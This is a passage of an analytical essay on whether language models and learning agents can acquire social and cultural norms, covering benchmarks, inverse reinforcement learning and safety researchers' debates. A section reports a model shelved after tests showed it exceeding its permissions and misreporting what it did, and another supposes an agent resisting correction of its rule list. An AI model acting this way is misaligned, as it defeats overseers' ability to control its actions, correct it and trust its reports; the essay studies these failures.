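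A written example of a norm describes what is going on. In real life, a learner has to work this out from what people do, and so does a model that processes video. *VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows, including *The Office* and *Home with Kids*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro proposed a norm for each clip, judged whether a character had followed or broken it, and cited evidence from the character's words and gestures. Three people from the relevant culture then corrected its work.

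The reviewers changed 18–26% of the entries for the American shows and 42–53% for the Chinese ones. Part of this difference may reflect disagreement among the three Chinese reviewers, who all agreed on only 14% of the items, compared with 54% for the three American reviewers. But reviewers who each rewrite a bad description will seldom write the same thing, so the low agreement may be a result of Gemini's mistakes.

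The researchers then tested seven smaller models on 542 items that most reviewers agreed on. These models did worse on the Chinese clips and were less able to cite gestures and expressions than spoken words. Larger models were no better at judging whether a character had followed the norm.

Even this test leaves out much of what a newcomer has to do, because the researchers told the models which norm to look for. Identifying the norm was apparently the harder part for people, since the reviewers mostly agreed on whether a character had followed a norm once they agreed on which one the scene involved. A guest who sees her host put down his cup has to work out for herself that the relevant norm is about when to leave.

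Other tests use video from the viewpoint of somebody in the scene, as a robot or a pair of smart glasses would record it. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses situations in which norms conflict. For example, when a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. A model has to choose the best action and the reason for it, and identify every acceptable action.

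A model can fail such a test because it doesn't know the norm or because it doesn't recognise what is happening. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between captions that differed by one noun or verb. LaViLa, an older model trained on millions of clips, chose the right noun 74% of the time but the right verb only 47% of the time. It could often identify a cup without being able to tell whether someone was offering it or taking it away, and the engineer in Iran mostly needs to know which of those is happening.

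A model can also get the right answer without using the video much. *EgoLink* (2026), a competition in social reasoning from first-person video, warns that answers can sound plausible even when nothing in the video supports them. For a clip of a funeral, a model could guess from the text alone that laughing is wrong. Varimalla and colleagues checked for this and found that their models needed the video to do well.

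### How much text does it take?

According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, large models are trained on hundreds of billions or even trillions of words. A child who heard 30,000 words every day from birth would have heard about 200 million by the age of 18. A model trained on a trillion words has had about 5,000 times as many.

Besides words, a child learns from people's reactions, such as her grandmother's expression or a scolding when she reaches for the last piece of cake. Much of the model's training text has nothing to do with manners. Nobody knows how many of those trillion words bear on whether it's acceptable to sing on a bus, so we can't say how many examples of a norm a model needs. Researchers could estimate this by training models on progressively smaller amounts of text and testing each one on the 555 scenarios.

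The results from the United States therefore show that text contains enough information to predict what Americans approve of, but not that a learner could do so from a small amount of it. A person who moves to a new country and reads about it for a year reads far less text than a model trained on a large part of what people there have ever put online.

Strimling and colleagues go further, arguing that a system can learn norms through statistical learning from language alone, and that this challenges theories that people need bodily experience of social life to learn norms. But the people who wrote the text had that experience, so the models learn from it second-hand. Developers also commonly train models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people prefer, so the models have probably learned from approval and disapproval as well as from text.

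People may also learn in a way that needs less evidence. In AIhub's *The secret to human brilliance that AI just can't match* (2026), Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang consider whether adults learn conventions by "satisficing", or settling for something good enough. Such a learner would adopt a rule once it worked well enough, even if she couldn't yet predict every case. She would need fewer examples than a model that tries to get every prediction right, but would make more mistakes about exceptions.

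### Do models act on the values they state?

A model can also judge other people's conduct by a consistent rule. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* asked 21 models whether somebody who had helped or refused to help another person now deserved a good or a bad reputation. Across 43,200 prompts, all but one model treated helping a person of good reputation as good and refusing to help as bad. But this shows only how the models judge other people, and they might not follow the same rule themselves.

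Two studies have compared the values that models state with what they then choose or write. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) asked six models about their values, then had them choose between actions in situations from different cultures. Their choices often did not match their stated values, and the frequency of mismatches varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models state the values relevant to 4,941 scenarios and then write dialogue for them. The dialogue did not always match the stated values, even when the models first reasoned explicitly about those values. For example, a model might say that honesty matters more than sparing someone's feelings, then write a scene in which a friend pretends to like a bad haircut.

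The same study tried to close the gap by having AI agents check the work at different stages. Correcting the reasoning helped less reliably than checking and rewriting the finished dialogue. If the agents ran on models similar to those that wrote the dialogue, lack of knowledge can't have been the whole problem, because the agents could recognise the mismatch in the finished text.

These results are limited evidence of how models behave, because the "actions" are choices and lines of dialogue with nothing at stake. Values can also conflict, so a model that praises the haircut may be putting kindness first in that case, as many people would. People don't always act on their stated values either. Without giving people the same scenarios, researchers can't say whether models are less consistent than the people whose writing they learned from.

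Even a model that always followed norms would have to decide whose to follow. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) looks at cases where a country's custom conflicts with a person's own preference. For example, if a user in Tehran wants to accept the first offer of coffee but custom is to refuse it, a model could help her accept politely or advise her to refuse. The models' answers depended more on the country and the situation than on the age or gender of the people involved. People's answers also differed, even within a country, so a model that breaks with custom is not necessarily making a mistake.

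### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers now give models tools and let them carry out long tasks with little supervision, so models act as well as produce text. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended in internal tests to exceed its permissions without checking first. In some tests it also did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

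This is stronger evidence of how the model behaves than a questionnaire would be, because the model was carrying out tasks rather than describing what it would do. But the public reports don't include how often it overstepped or what it did in those cases. They describe more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model, but don't give the size of the increase.

We can learn little from this case about what the model knew. Suppose a user asks it to fix one file and it rewrites three others. It may have misunderstood the limits of the request, which would be a failure of knowledge. Or it may have understood the limits and exceeded them because that finished the job. The inaccurate reports seem to support the second explanation, since people who hide what they did usually know they shouldn't have done it. But a model can also leave out steps because it summarises a long task badly.

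OpenAI could test this by showing the model a record of the finished task in a new conversation and asking which steps the user had authorised. If it picked out the three extra files, it could recognise the rule but had broken it anyway. If it saw nothing wrong, it would need clearer instructions or better examples. Even the first result would leave some doubt, because a model might apply a rule correctly when asked about it but not in the middle of a long task. The students in the study by Landis and colleagues had the same difficulty.

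Staying within the scope of a task is also a different problem from learning unwritten manners, because users often state the limits. When a model ignores a stated limit, a shortage of examples can't explain the failure. A model would have to work out other limits that users leave unstated. Most office workers, for example, would know that permission to tidy a shared folder doesn't include deleting a colleague's drafts.

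NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Training a model to keep going could also make it more likely to work around restrictions. Jain said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, but neither report establishes that this particular trade-off caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards for finishing hard tasks and count how often each exceeded its permissions.

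## Can an artificial agent learn a group's values from its behaviour?

Language models learn norms mostly from what people write. A machine could also infer what people care about from what they do. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains an agent to maximise a reward function it is given.

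Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a reward function is more useful than a copy of people's behaviour when a machine has to do better than those people or cope with new situations. Copying would be simpler, but a machine that copied the engineer's Iranian colleagues would learn to decline the boss's coffee without learning what to do when he offers a lift home. If it had inferred that they care about not imposing on a superior, it could make a reasonable guess.

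### From choices to rewards

The researcher first records what someone chose and what else she could have chosen. He then assumes that people choose better options more often, though not every time. Finally, he searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The most common version of the assumption is the softmax, or Boltzmann, formula:

P(*a*) = exp(*β* *r*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*β* *r*(*b*)).

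Here P(*a*) is the probability that the person chooses option *a*, *r*(*a*) is the reward she gets from it, and exp is the exponential function. The sum runs over every option *b* open to her, including *a*, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter, *β*, sets how consistently she picks the better option. She chooses at random if *β* is 0, and almost always picks the best option if *β* is very large. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula on the grounds that it is the most random of all the ways of choosing that earn a person a given average reward, so it adds no other assumptions about how she decides.

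Suppose a player in a game meets someone who needs help ten times, and helps eight times. With only two options, the formula reduces to

ln(P(help) / P(not help)) = *β* × (*r*(help) − *r*(not help)).

The odds of helping are 8 to 2, or 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39. If *β* is 1, helping is worth 1.39 more to her than not helping, but if *β* is 10, it is worth only 0.139 more. The same ten choices therefore fit both a player who cares a good deal about helping but chooses carelessly and one who cares only slightly but chooses consistently.

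More data would give a more precise estimate of *β* multiplied by the reward difference, but no amount of it would show how to divide the product between them. With ten encounters, the 95% confidence interval around 1.39 runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, so the player might not care about helping at all. If she helped 80 times out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 0.9 and 1.9.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers commonly assume that *β* is 1. To estimate it instead, they need choices whose rewards they already know. For example, they could have the player choose between two buttons, one of which pays a dollar more. If she presses the better one 73% of the time, *β* is about 1 per dollar, and helping is worth about $1.39 to her. If she presses the wrong one only about once in 20,000 tries, *β* is about 10 per dollar, and helping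 is worth about 14 cents. This method works only if she is as careful about helping as she is about money.

Using the wrong *β* for a single person is often harmless. If the error only multiplies all her inferred rewards by ten, her preferences stay in the same order, and a machine acting for her would make the same decisions. The error matters when *β* varies, because someone who concentrates on her own score and hardly notices the other player may look as if she cares less about him than she does. It also matters when a machine has to weigh one person's wishes against another's, since it could mistake consistent choices for strong preferences.

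Choices also reveal rewards only up to constant shifts, according to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), so adding 5 to the rewards for both helping and not helping doesn't change which one an agent chooses. In tasks with several steps, a researcher could also add a bonus for entering the kitchen and an equal penalty for leaving it without changing the agent's behaviour, with a small adjustment if later rewards count for less. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a proof that expert behaviour can't distinguish such reward functions.

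Researchers can manage these ambiguities by setting one reward to zero by convention, or by watching people in several different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if the environments differ enough, what a machine learns will transfer to a new environment even if it never identifies the exact rewards.

### When people don't do what they want

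Watching people in more environments does not help with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They divide an explanation of somebody's behaviour into two parts. The reward function represents what she wants, and the "planner" turns what she wants into actions, with whatever biases and mistakes she has. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Take a player who always helps when asked:

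| What she wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | She helps whatever she wants |
| To help | She does what she wants at each moment |
| Not to help | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching.

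Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity doesn't rule out any of the three explanations, even the third, which sounds perverse and which a scientist would normally reject for a simpler one. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program contains a full description of her behaviour, each explanation takes very little extra code. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the program would need to specify why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

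Even a realistic explanation of a person's choices has a counterpart that fits them equally well, in which she wants the opposite and always acts against her wishes. The counterpart is about as simple, because a program can produce it by adding two minus signs. In the softmax formula, it corresponds to a negative *β*. If *β* is −1, the player who helped eight times out of ten values helping at 1.39 less than not helping, so the best way to please her would be to stop her from helping anybody. A machine that judged explanations only by accuracy and simplicity would have no reason to prefer either one.

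Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about mirror images for any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the silly ones. They support the conjecture by pointing to how many details about human bias a realistic explanation would need, and to how long people have failed to find a simple theory of rationality. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a machine could not work out whether she wants to help by preferring simpler explanations.

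People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and think a machine would need some too. The most basic is that people tend to do what they want, which makes *β* positive and rules out the third explanation. The softmax formula also assumes that departures from what people want are random.

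People's mistakes are often systematic rather than random. A player may keep every onion in a cooking game because she looks only a few seconds ahead, even though she wants the other cook to do well. A machine that treats this as random error will infer that she is selfish, and will become more confident of it as she repeats the mistake. *Human irrationality* (2021) therefore gives formulas for particular biases, including short-sightedness, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. With the right formula, a machine could discount the mistake.

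*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested a simpler way to learn from biased choosers, which is to estimate *β* from data instead of modelling the bias. It compared a learner that did this with one that assumed *β* was 1 and one that knew the true model of the bias. Estimating *β* helped, but it could not always make up for not knowing the bias. This makes sense, since *β* measures how erratic someone's choices are but not the direction in which she errs.

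*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also proposes varying *β* so that a machine gives less weight to judgments that are probably biased, but somebody still has to decide which judgments those are. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that machines need richer models of how people with limited time and attention decide. Better psychology can supply such models, but deciding that a choice was a mistake rather than a preference always requires an assumption about what people want.

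### Habit, fear and disagreement

Habit is a realistic counterpart to the first explanation in the table. A player might pass onions to her partner because an earlier game required it, without caring whether he gets any. She might also help because she fears punishment, which is an example of what Kelman calls compliance. In both cases, a machine given only "helped" or "did not help" would conclude that she values helping.

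More varied observations can help a machine infer why someone helps her partner. If she stops when nobody is watching, she was probably doing it for the audience. If she goes on passing onions to a partner who already has plenty, it may be a habit. But the machine has to see such situations, and its description of them has to include whether anybody is watching. A machine that observed UN diplomats in New York only after the city started taking away their licence plates would have inferred that Kuwaitis and Norwegians cared about parking rules almost equally. It would have needed records from before then to detect how differently they behaved when nobody could punish them.

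Manners cause a similar problem. Suppose a machine watches Iranians decline coffee when someone first offers it, and can classify each response only as "accept" or "decline". It would infer that they don't much like coffee. To avoid this mistake, it needs to distinguish a first offer from a third, but a researcher who has never heard of taarof, the Iranian etiquette behind these refusals, might not think to record the difference.

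Learning from a group is harder than learning from one person because its members disagree. If a group helps 80% of the time, everyone in it may help in eight encounters out of ten, or eight people in ten may always help and the other two never. With *β* at 1, a single reward function fitted to the pooled choices would make the reward for helping 1.39 higher than for not helping in both cases, so disagreement between people would look like inconsistency within each person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid this by grouping people who make similar trade-offs and learning a separate set of priorities for each group. The paper tests this method only in artificial environments, so its results don't show how well the method would sort real people.

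### Sharing onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tried inverse reinforcement learning on real people from two cultural groups. They recruited 190 American adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had found Latinos in the United States to be more collectivistic on average.

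Participants played a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The other cook was a computer program, though participants didn't know this. In the first of three one-minute rounds, the participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other cook had to walk much further for its onions. The participant could help by putting an onion on a "bridge" between the kitchens, but this left less time for their own soup. The other cook called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

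Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less than half the typical spread within either group, so many White participants shared more than many Latino ones. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and Oliveira and colleagues say that gender and political leaning also influenced how people played. Some of what they attribute to culture could therefore have another cause.

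The agents trained on 2,958 short sequences cut from recordings of the first round. Each sequence began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. Only 476 (16%) ended in sharing. The sequences came from 300 minutes of play, a tiny amount of data compared with what language models train on.

The researchers described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the cook's distance from the stove and whether the other cook had an onion. A neural network turned these numbers into a reward. The training then repeated four steps:

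1. Train a simulated cook to earn as much as possible under the current reward function.
2. Count how often the simulated cook reaches each situation.
3. Compare this with how often the participants reached it.
4. Adjust the network to bring the simulated cook's counts closer to the participants'.

The researchers did this separately for Latino participants, White participants, all the sequences that ended in sharing, and all those that didn't. They then compared how much reward each function gave to sharing an onion and to cooking with it. The Latino participants' function gave more reward to sharing, relative to cooking, than the White participants' function did, and both fell between the functions for the sharing and non-sharing sequences.

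In that kitchen, an agent that copied each group's average behaviour would have shown the same difference, as the researchers acknowledge. They therefore applied the reward functions, without further training, to six new layouts in which sharing took more or fewer steps. The Latino-trained agent favoured sharing more than the White-trained one in all six. This is better evidence that the agents had learned something they could reuse, although the game and the numbers used to describe it were unchanged. It would be useful to know whether an agent trained to copy people's moves would have done as well.

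#### From onions to money

The most ambitious test used a different game. Each agent had an unpredictable income and chose at every step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers applied two of the rewards learned in the kitchen to money. The reward for "other agent has onion" became the reward for the other agent having any money, and the reward for "onions in pot" became the reward for an agent having some money itself. Having money was worth 1 to every agent.

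| Agent | Reward when the other agent has money |
|---|---|
| Trained only on sequences without sharing | 0 |
| Trained on White participants | 0.08 |
| Trained on Latino participants | 0.27 |
| Trained only on sequences with sharing | 1 |

The Latino-trained agent gave money away more often than the White-trained one. But most of the generalisation happened when the researchers decided that an onion was like money. After that, the result was unsurprising, because the Latino-trained agent had a reward of 0.27 for the same act and the White-trained agent had 0.08. A newcomer has to notice for herself that sharing food and lending money might express the same value, which is arguably the difficult part.

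No people played the money game, so it is also unclear whether the agents acted as people from each group would have. Latino participants might not have given more than White ones. Oliveira and colleagues mention research in which Maasai men in East Africa behaved differently in an economic game when the researcher linked it to a local tradition of gift-giving. If people's generosity depends so much on what they think a situation is about, a reward learned from the onion game may be a poor guide to how they treat money.

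Even within the kitchen, one minute of play could change how people behaved. In the second round, the participants had the worse kitchen, and half of them got help from the other cook. Only those who got help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round. An agent trained on the third round would probably have learned different "values" from the same 300 people.

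The stakes were also low, because participants got the same pay however much soup they made. Sharing an onion meant losing a few points in a game, and some may have shared because the other cook kept asking. The experiment shows that a machine can learn a small difference in average behaviour between two groups and reproduce it in similar situations. It provides little evidence about why the participants shared, or whether the method would work where values conflict.

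The preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), called the results the first demonstration, to the researchers' knowledge, that AI agents could potentially keep learning values by observing and interacting with people. The published version more modestly calls them a proof of concept, which is more accurate because the agents learned from recordings and didn't interact with anybody.

### How many examples would a machine need?

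An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, tries to estimate how much behaviour a machine would have to watch to learn human values in general. It uses a formula from early work on inverse reinforcement learning by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng:

*m* = 2*k* / (*ε*(1 − *γ*))² × ln(2*k*/*δ*).

Here *m* is the number of demonstrations, each a full sequence of actions, and *k* is the number of features that the reward depends on. The discount factor *γ* sets how far ahead rewards matter, *ε* is the error the machine may make, and *δ* is the probability that it does worse than that. The essay sets *ε* to 0.1 and *δ* to 0.05, which gives these numbers:

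| How far ahead rewards matter | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (*γ* = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (*γ* = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that machines could never learn human values from behaviour if those values had a thousand independent dimensions, but might be able to if the values had about ten. It suggests that human values may have few dimensions, because evolution could influence behaviour only through a small number of simple signals in the brain.

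Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough to guarantee a good result, even in unfavourable cases, but it doesn't show that a machine needs that many. With 18 features and the shorter horizon, that number is about 2.4 million, whereas Oliveira and colleagues used 2,958. The comparison is loose, because the formula doesn't cover neural networks and Oliveira and colleagues weren't trying to guarantee a result. Still, a machine can evidently learn something about a group from far fewer demonstrations than the formula gives.

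The essay also proposes a test in which people say which of two options they prefer. If human values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's answers should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and then level off. The figure of 150 is little more than a guess. The essay expects the number to grow somewhere between *k* log *k* and *k*², where *k* is the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions, that gives between about 23 and 100, before multiplying by an unknown constant. After a few hours' work, the author claims to be confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers. The prediction is easy to test, and finding no levelling-off anywhere near 150 comparisons would count against the idea.

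Commenters objected that a value can be complicated even if it has few dimensions. A language model may represent how good something is along a single direction, but that direction is useful only because the model has already learned a great deal about good behaviour. Similarly, one commenter argued, a model may have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number.

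This objection is convincing, and arithmetic supports it. The answers to 150 comparisons contain at most 150 bits. That is enough to specify ten priorities quite precisely, such as how much someone values fairness relative to loyalty, but far too little to teach a machine what counts as fair at work, between siblings or in a queue. So the small estimate, if it is right, applies only to a learner that already understands the values and only needs to learn how a particular person or group ranks them. A language model might be such a learner, because it has already learned a lot from text about what people approve of.

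### Training language models on a culture's norms

Some researchers have tried to give language models the norms of a particular country through extra training. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, took inspiration from how people learn through imitation, instruction and understanding others' intentions. They had a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, play both characters in conversations set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom. In one setting, they replaced a bar in London with a teahouse in Suzhou. A model then labelled the intention behind each remark, such as showing humility to somebody older, and they trained smaller models on the conversations and labels.

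To test the smaller models, the researchers gave each one descriptions of 1,000 real World Values Survey respondents per country and asked it to answer 44 of the survey's questions as each respondent would. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, from matching 32% of the individual answers to matching 40%. Its distribution of answers also came closer to the real one, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence falling from 0.60 to 0.51. Six of the seven models improved on that measure, some barely, and the seventh got slightly worse.

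Liu and colleagues checked whether any extra training would have had the same effect. Training the 8B model on conversations about mathematics reduced the divergence only to 0.58, so the content of the social conversations mattered. Training it on conversations without the labels reduced the divergence to 0.57, and training it on the labels alone didn't help.

No one from the countries took part in the conversations, so the smaller models in effect learned from another model's portrayal of each country. Liu and colleagues warn that such conversations may contain stereotypes. They also gave the large model information from a cultural map that other researchers had built from the World Values Survey, the same survey they used for testing. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from survey results passed on by the large model rather than from interaction.

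In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the survey more directly. They picked 62 questions on which countries' most common answers differed, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement, such as that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions for nine countries. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave it a reward of +1 if an answer supported one of the country's statements, −1 if it contradicted any of them, and 0 otherwise. When the researchers labelled 101 answers by hand using the statements for China, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs 81% of the time.

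This is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the researchers wrote the reward function from a survey and the model did not have to infer it from behaviour. The reward was also based on majority opinion. If 60% of a country agrees with a statement and 40% disagrees, the model loses a point whenever it gives the minority's view, so a model that maximised its reward would never express that view.

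The two teams used four kinds of test between them:

| Test | Used for | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Both methods | Answer survey questions |
| Hofstede's values questionnaire | CultureRL | Answer survey questions |
| Content moderation | CultureRL | Label offensive, hateful or biased text in nine languages |
| Open questions | CultureRL | Write answers for GPT-4o to compare |

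None of these tests measures how the model itself behaves. On the World Values Survey, training one model with rewards for all nine countries raised its average similarity to the real answers from 72 to 83 out of 100, compared with 79 for training on example answers. Because the rewards came from the same survey, this mostly shows that the model learned what its trainers rewarded. The content moderation result is more independent. The average score rose from 41 to 48, compared with 42 for training on examples. But the model is still judging other people's words, for example by recognising an insult in Turkish.

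On the open questions, GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's answers for most countries, but it had been given each country's survey statements, so it was again judging agreement with the survey. However, Zhao and colleagues also report that the model trained on examples could pick a country's usual answer to a survey question but reverted to neutral, general advice when it wrote freely. When an Iraqi user asked whether someone who had cut off his family should still pay for their care, that model offered "considerations", while the CultureRL model said yes and explained how important family is in Iraq.

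Zhao and colleagues describe their method as "internalizing" cultural norms. To test for internalization in Kelman's sense, researchers would have to give the trained model a task that doesn't mention culture or values. They could ask it to arrange a week of meetings for an Iraqi employee whose father is ill and see whether it leaves time for hospital visits.

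## What do the human findings imply for artificial agents?

The AI safety researcher Chris van Merwijk has suggested that a machine learns values more "naturally" the more people teach it as they would a child. For example, a household robot might learn not to clear a plate while someone is still eating because the person objects. It would be less natural for a laboratory to hire thousands of people to sit at screens and score simulated agents in bizarre situations. Van Merwijk would be warier of the laboratory's approach, though he doesn't rule it out. Nobody really understands how brains represent values, so people who give feedback in an unfamiliar format may fail to pass on some of what they know.

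Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, doubted the comparison with parents. He suspected that genes fix important parts of people's values, and that children pick up culture mostly from their peers and from older children. As a boy he downloaded music illegally and didn't tell his parents because they considered it theft.

Byrnes then argued that the hard part would be making a machine want to learn and follow a culture's norms, because a capable machine that wanted to should manage somehow. There are evidently several ways to learn a culture. The natural way to learn Bedouin culture is to grow up as a Bedouin, but an adult can learn it quite well by going to live among Bedouins, and to a lesser extent by reading about it and watching YouTube videos. The research on migrants can help to test this argument.

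Van Merwijk replied that anyone who had built a machine with a goal that pointed to Bedouin culture would already have solved the whole problem, and that how the machine then learned the details would not matter.

### Two ways of wanting to behave like a Londoner

Byrnes answered by distinguishing two machines that an observer couldn't tell apart on a typical day. One has the goal of following London's norms, whatever they are. The other has the goal of following 500 particular rules, such as speaking English, avoiding public nudity and not licking strangers, which happen to be London's norms as it understands them.

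Over time the two machines would behave differently. Suppose the list is perfect when written, but 2% of London's norms change every year. After ten years, about 90 of the 500 rules will be out of date. The machine that cares about the list will go on following them, even if it has learned that Londoners have changed their minds, while the other will update its behaviour as soon as it detects the change.

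An error in the list has the same effect on the first day. For example, the list might include a rule to stand on the left of an escalator, when Londoners stand on the right and walk on the left. If the machine's goal is to follow London's norms, the sighs of people behind it are evidence that it has made a mistake. If its goal is to follow the list, it may understand the sighs equally well but has no reason to move. It even has a reason to stop its owners from correcting the list, because with a different list it would break a rule it now aims to follow.

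The open-ended motive has dangers of its own. "London's norms" could mean what most Londoners do or what they approve of, and a machine that wrongly settled on the first might litter wherever most people do. The machine could also change Londoners so that their norms were easier to follow. And it would adopt any norm that London came to accept, even a cruel one.

Byrnes would describe building a machine with the open-ended motive as great progress towards safe AI that avoids "solving value learning", since the machine would then do the learning itself. He admits that his definitions may not be standard, and part of the disagreement is about terminology. If value learning includes coming to pursue what people value, van Merwijk is right that supplying the motive solves most of the problem. But Byrnes is right that, in practice, designers wouldn't have to know London's norms or write them down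 before building such a machine.

### Would a machine learn as a newcomer does?

Byrnes's argument rests on three premises:

1. Adults can learn the norms of a society they did not grow up in.
2. A capable machine could learn them from similar evidence.
3. A learner that knows the norms and wants to follow them will mostly do so.

If they are all true, the main thing left to work out is how to give a machine the motive.

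The evidence on migrants supports Byrnes's claim about adults for everyday rules, but less so for norms that come up rarely or that locals are too polite to enforce. The claim also covers only learning and following norms. Adults who move to a new society seem to change their values partially at best, so their experience gives no reason to think that a machine would adopt a society's values just by living among its members.

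Someone who knows a norm and wants to follow it usually can if the norm is as simple as refusing a cup of coffee, but harder norms also take skill. Students who had only read about Black American culture couldn't act on what they had read, though practice might close this sort of gap. A more serious difficulty is that learners usually want several things at once. A salesman who sincerely wants to be polite may still interrupt his host if he wants the contract more. Similarly, an artificial agent would have to give following norms priority over finishing its task.

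The remaining premise, about machines, is the hardest to test with evidence from people. A newcomer to a Bedouin camp may never have seen a desert, but she and her hosts all know what it is like to be thirsty, to be embarrassed and to want to be liked. She also knows not to push an old man out of his seat, because that was wrong at home too. She mostly has to learn how the two societies differ, whereas a machine with no human background would also have to learn everything they have in common.

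#### The wince

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have long argued that superintelligent machines would probably not share human goals. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why people's shared biology might matter. Early humans had to guess what others would do. Brains are complicated, but each person had one much like everybody else's and could use it as a template by imagining being the other person. This imagining also affects people's own feelings, so they wince when someone drops a rock on his toe. On this account, much of human sympathy is a side effect of a shortcut for predicting other people.

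A neural network can't take this shortcut, because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain. It has to build its model of people from scratch, and it might learn to predict exactly when a person will feel pain without having anything like a wince itself. The essay compares this to robot arms. Somebody who had only seen living arms might expect a robot's arm to need soft skin and blood, but it works with metal and electricity instead. Similarly, a machine might use explicit calculation for things that people do through friendship or sympathy.

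The essay also rejects the idea that developers could simply raise an AI like a child. Culture shapes people's values partly because of how their brains react to it. For example, according to the essay, the belief that God made all human beings played a real part in ending most slavery, and humanity might not have reached the same conclusion without it. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to such ideas, and its history would have drifted further and further from ours. Even people raised in the same culture end up with quite different values, which suggests that upbringing would not give engineers the consistent results they need.

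Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their story about empathy is oversimplified, and it is also hard to test. But it raises two separate worries: that a machine without human biology will struggle to predict what people approve of, and that it won't care what they approve of.

Language models are good evidence against the worry that an agent without a human body couldn't predict human norms. GPT-4.5 predicted Americans' everyday norms very accurately, although its training text was written by people who have bodies and who described at length how it feels to stub a toe. The models also seem to have learned what human societies share better than how they differ, which is the reverse of a newcomer's position. They would probably classify shoving the old man as wrong, but might well give her poor advice about when to leave his tent.

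Neither accurate predictions nor studies of migrants settle whether a machine would care about a society's norms. The migrant studies compared cultures, but everyone in them had a human brain, so the results can't show how much of the learning depended on biology. People high in psychopathy are a partial exception, since they mostly know the norms without sharing the feelings behind them. Byrnes cites them as a reason to worry more about what a machine finds rewarding than about how it generalises from examples. But their minds are otherwise human, so they too are an imperfect guide to machines.

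Even a machine that sincerely wanted to help people could have trouble working out what they want. It can't infer their wishes from their behaviour unless it knows how those wishes lead to actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing more behaviour won't tell it this. It would have to learn how people think, and be very careful until it had. People's writing can help, because they have written a great deal about what they want, what they regret and why they made mistakes, but the machine still has to assume that they mostly mean what they write.

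#### Values as language

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks people's values depend much less on their biology. On his account, people learn concepts such as "honest" and "fair" largely from language, by predicting what they will hear next, roughly as a language model does. A more basic reward system handles needs such as food and warmth but gives little guidance once those are met. People then rely on their culture's ideas about what they *should* do. Praise and blame attach good or bad feelings to the concepts, and people come to want to live up to them.

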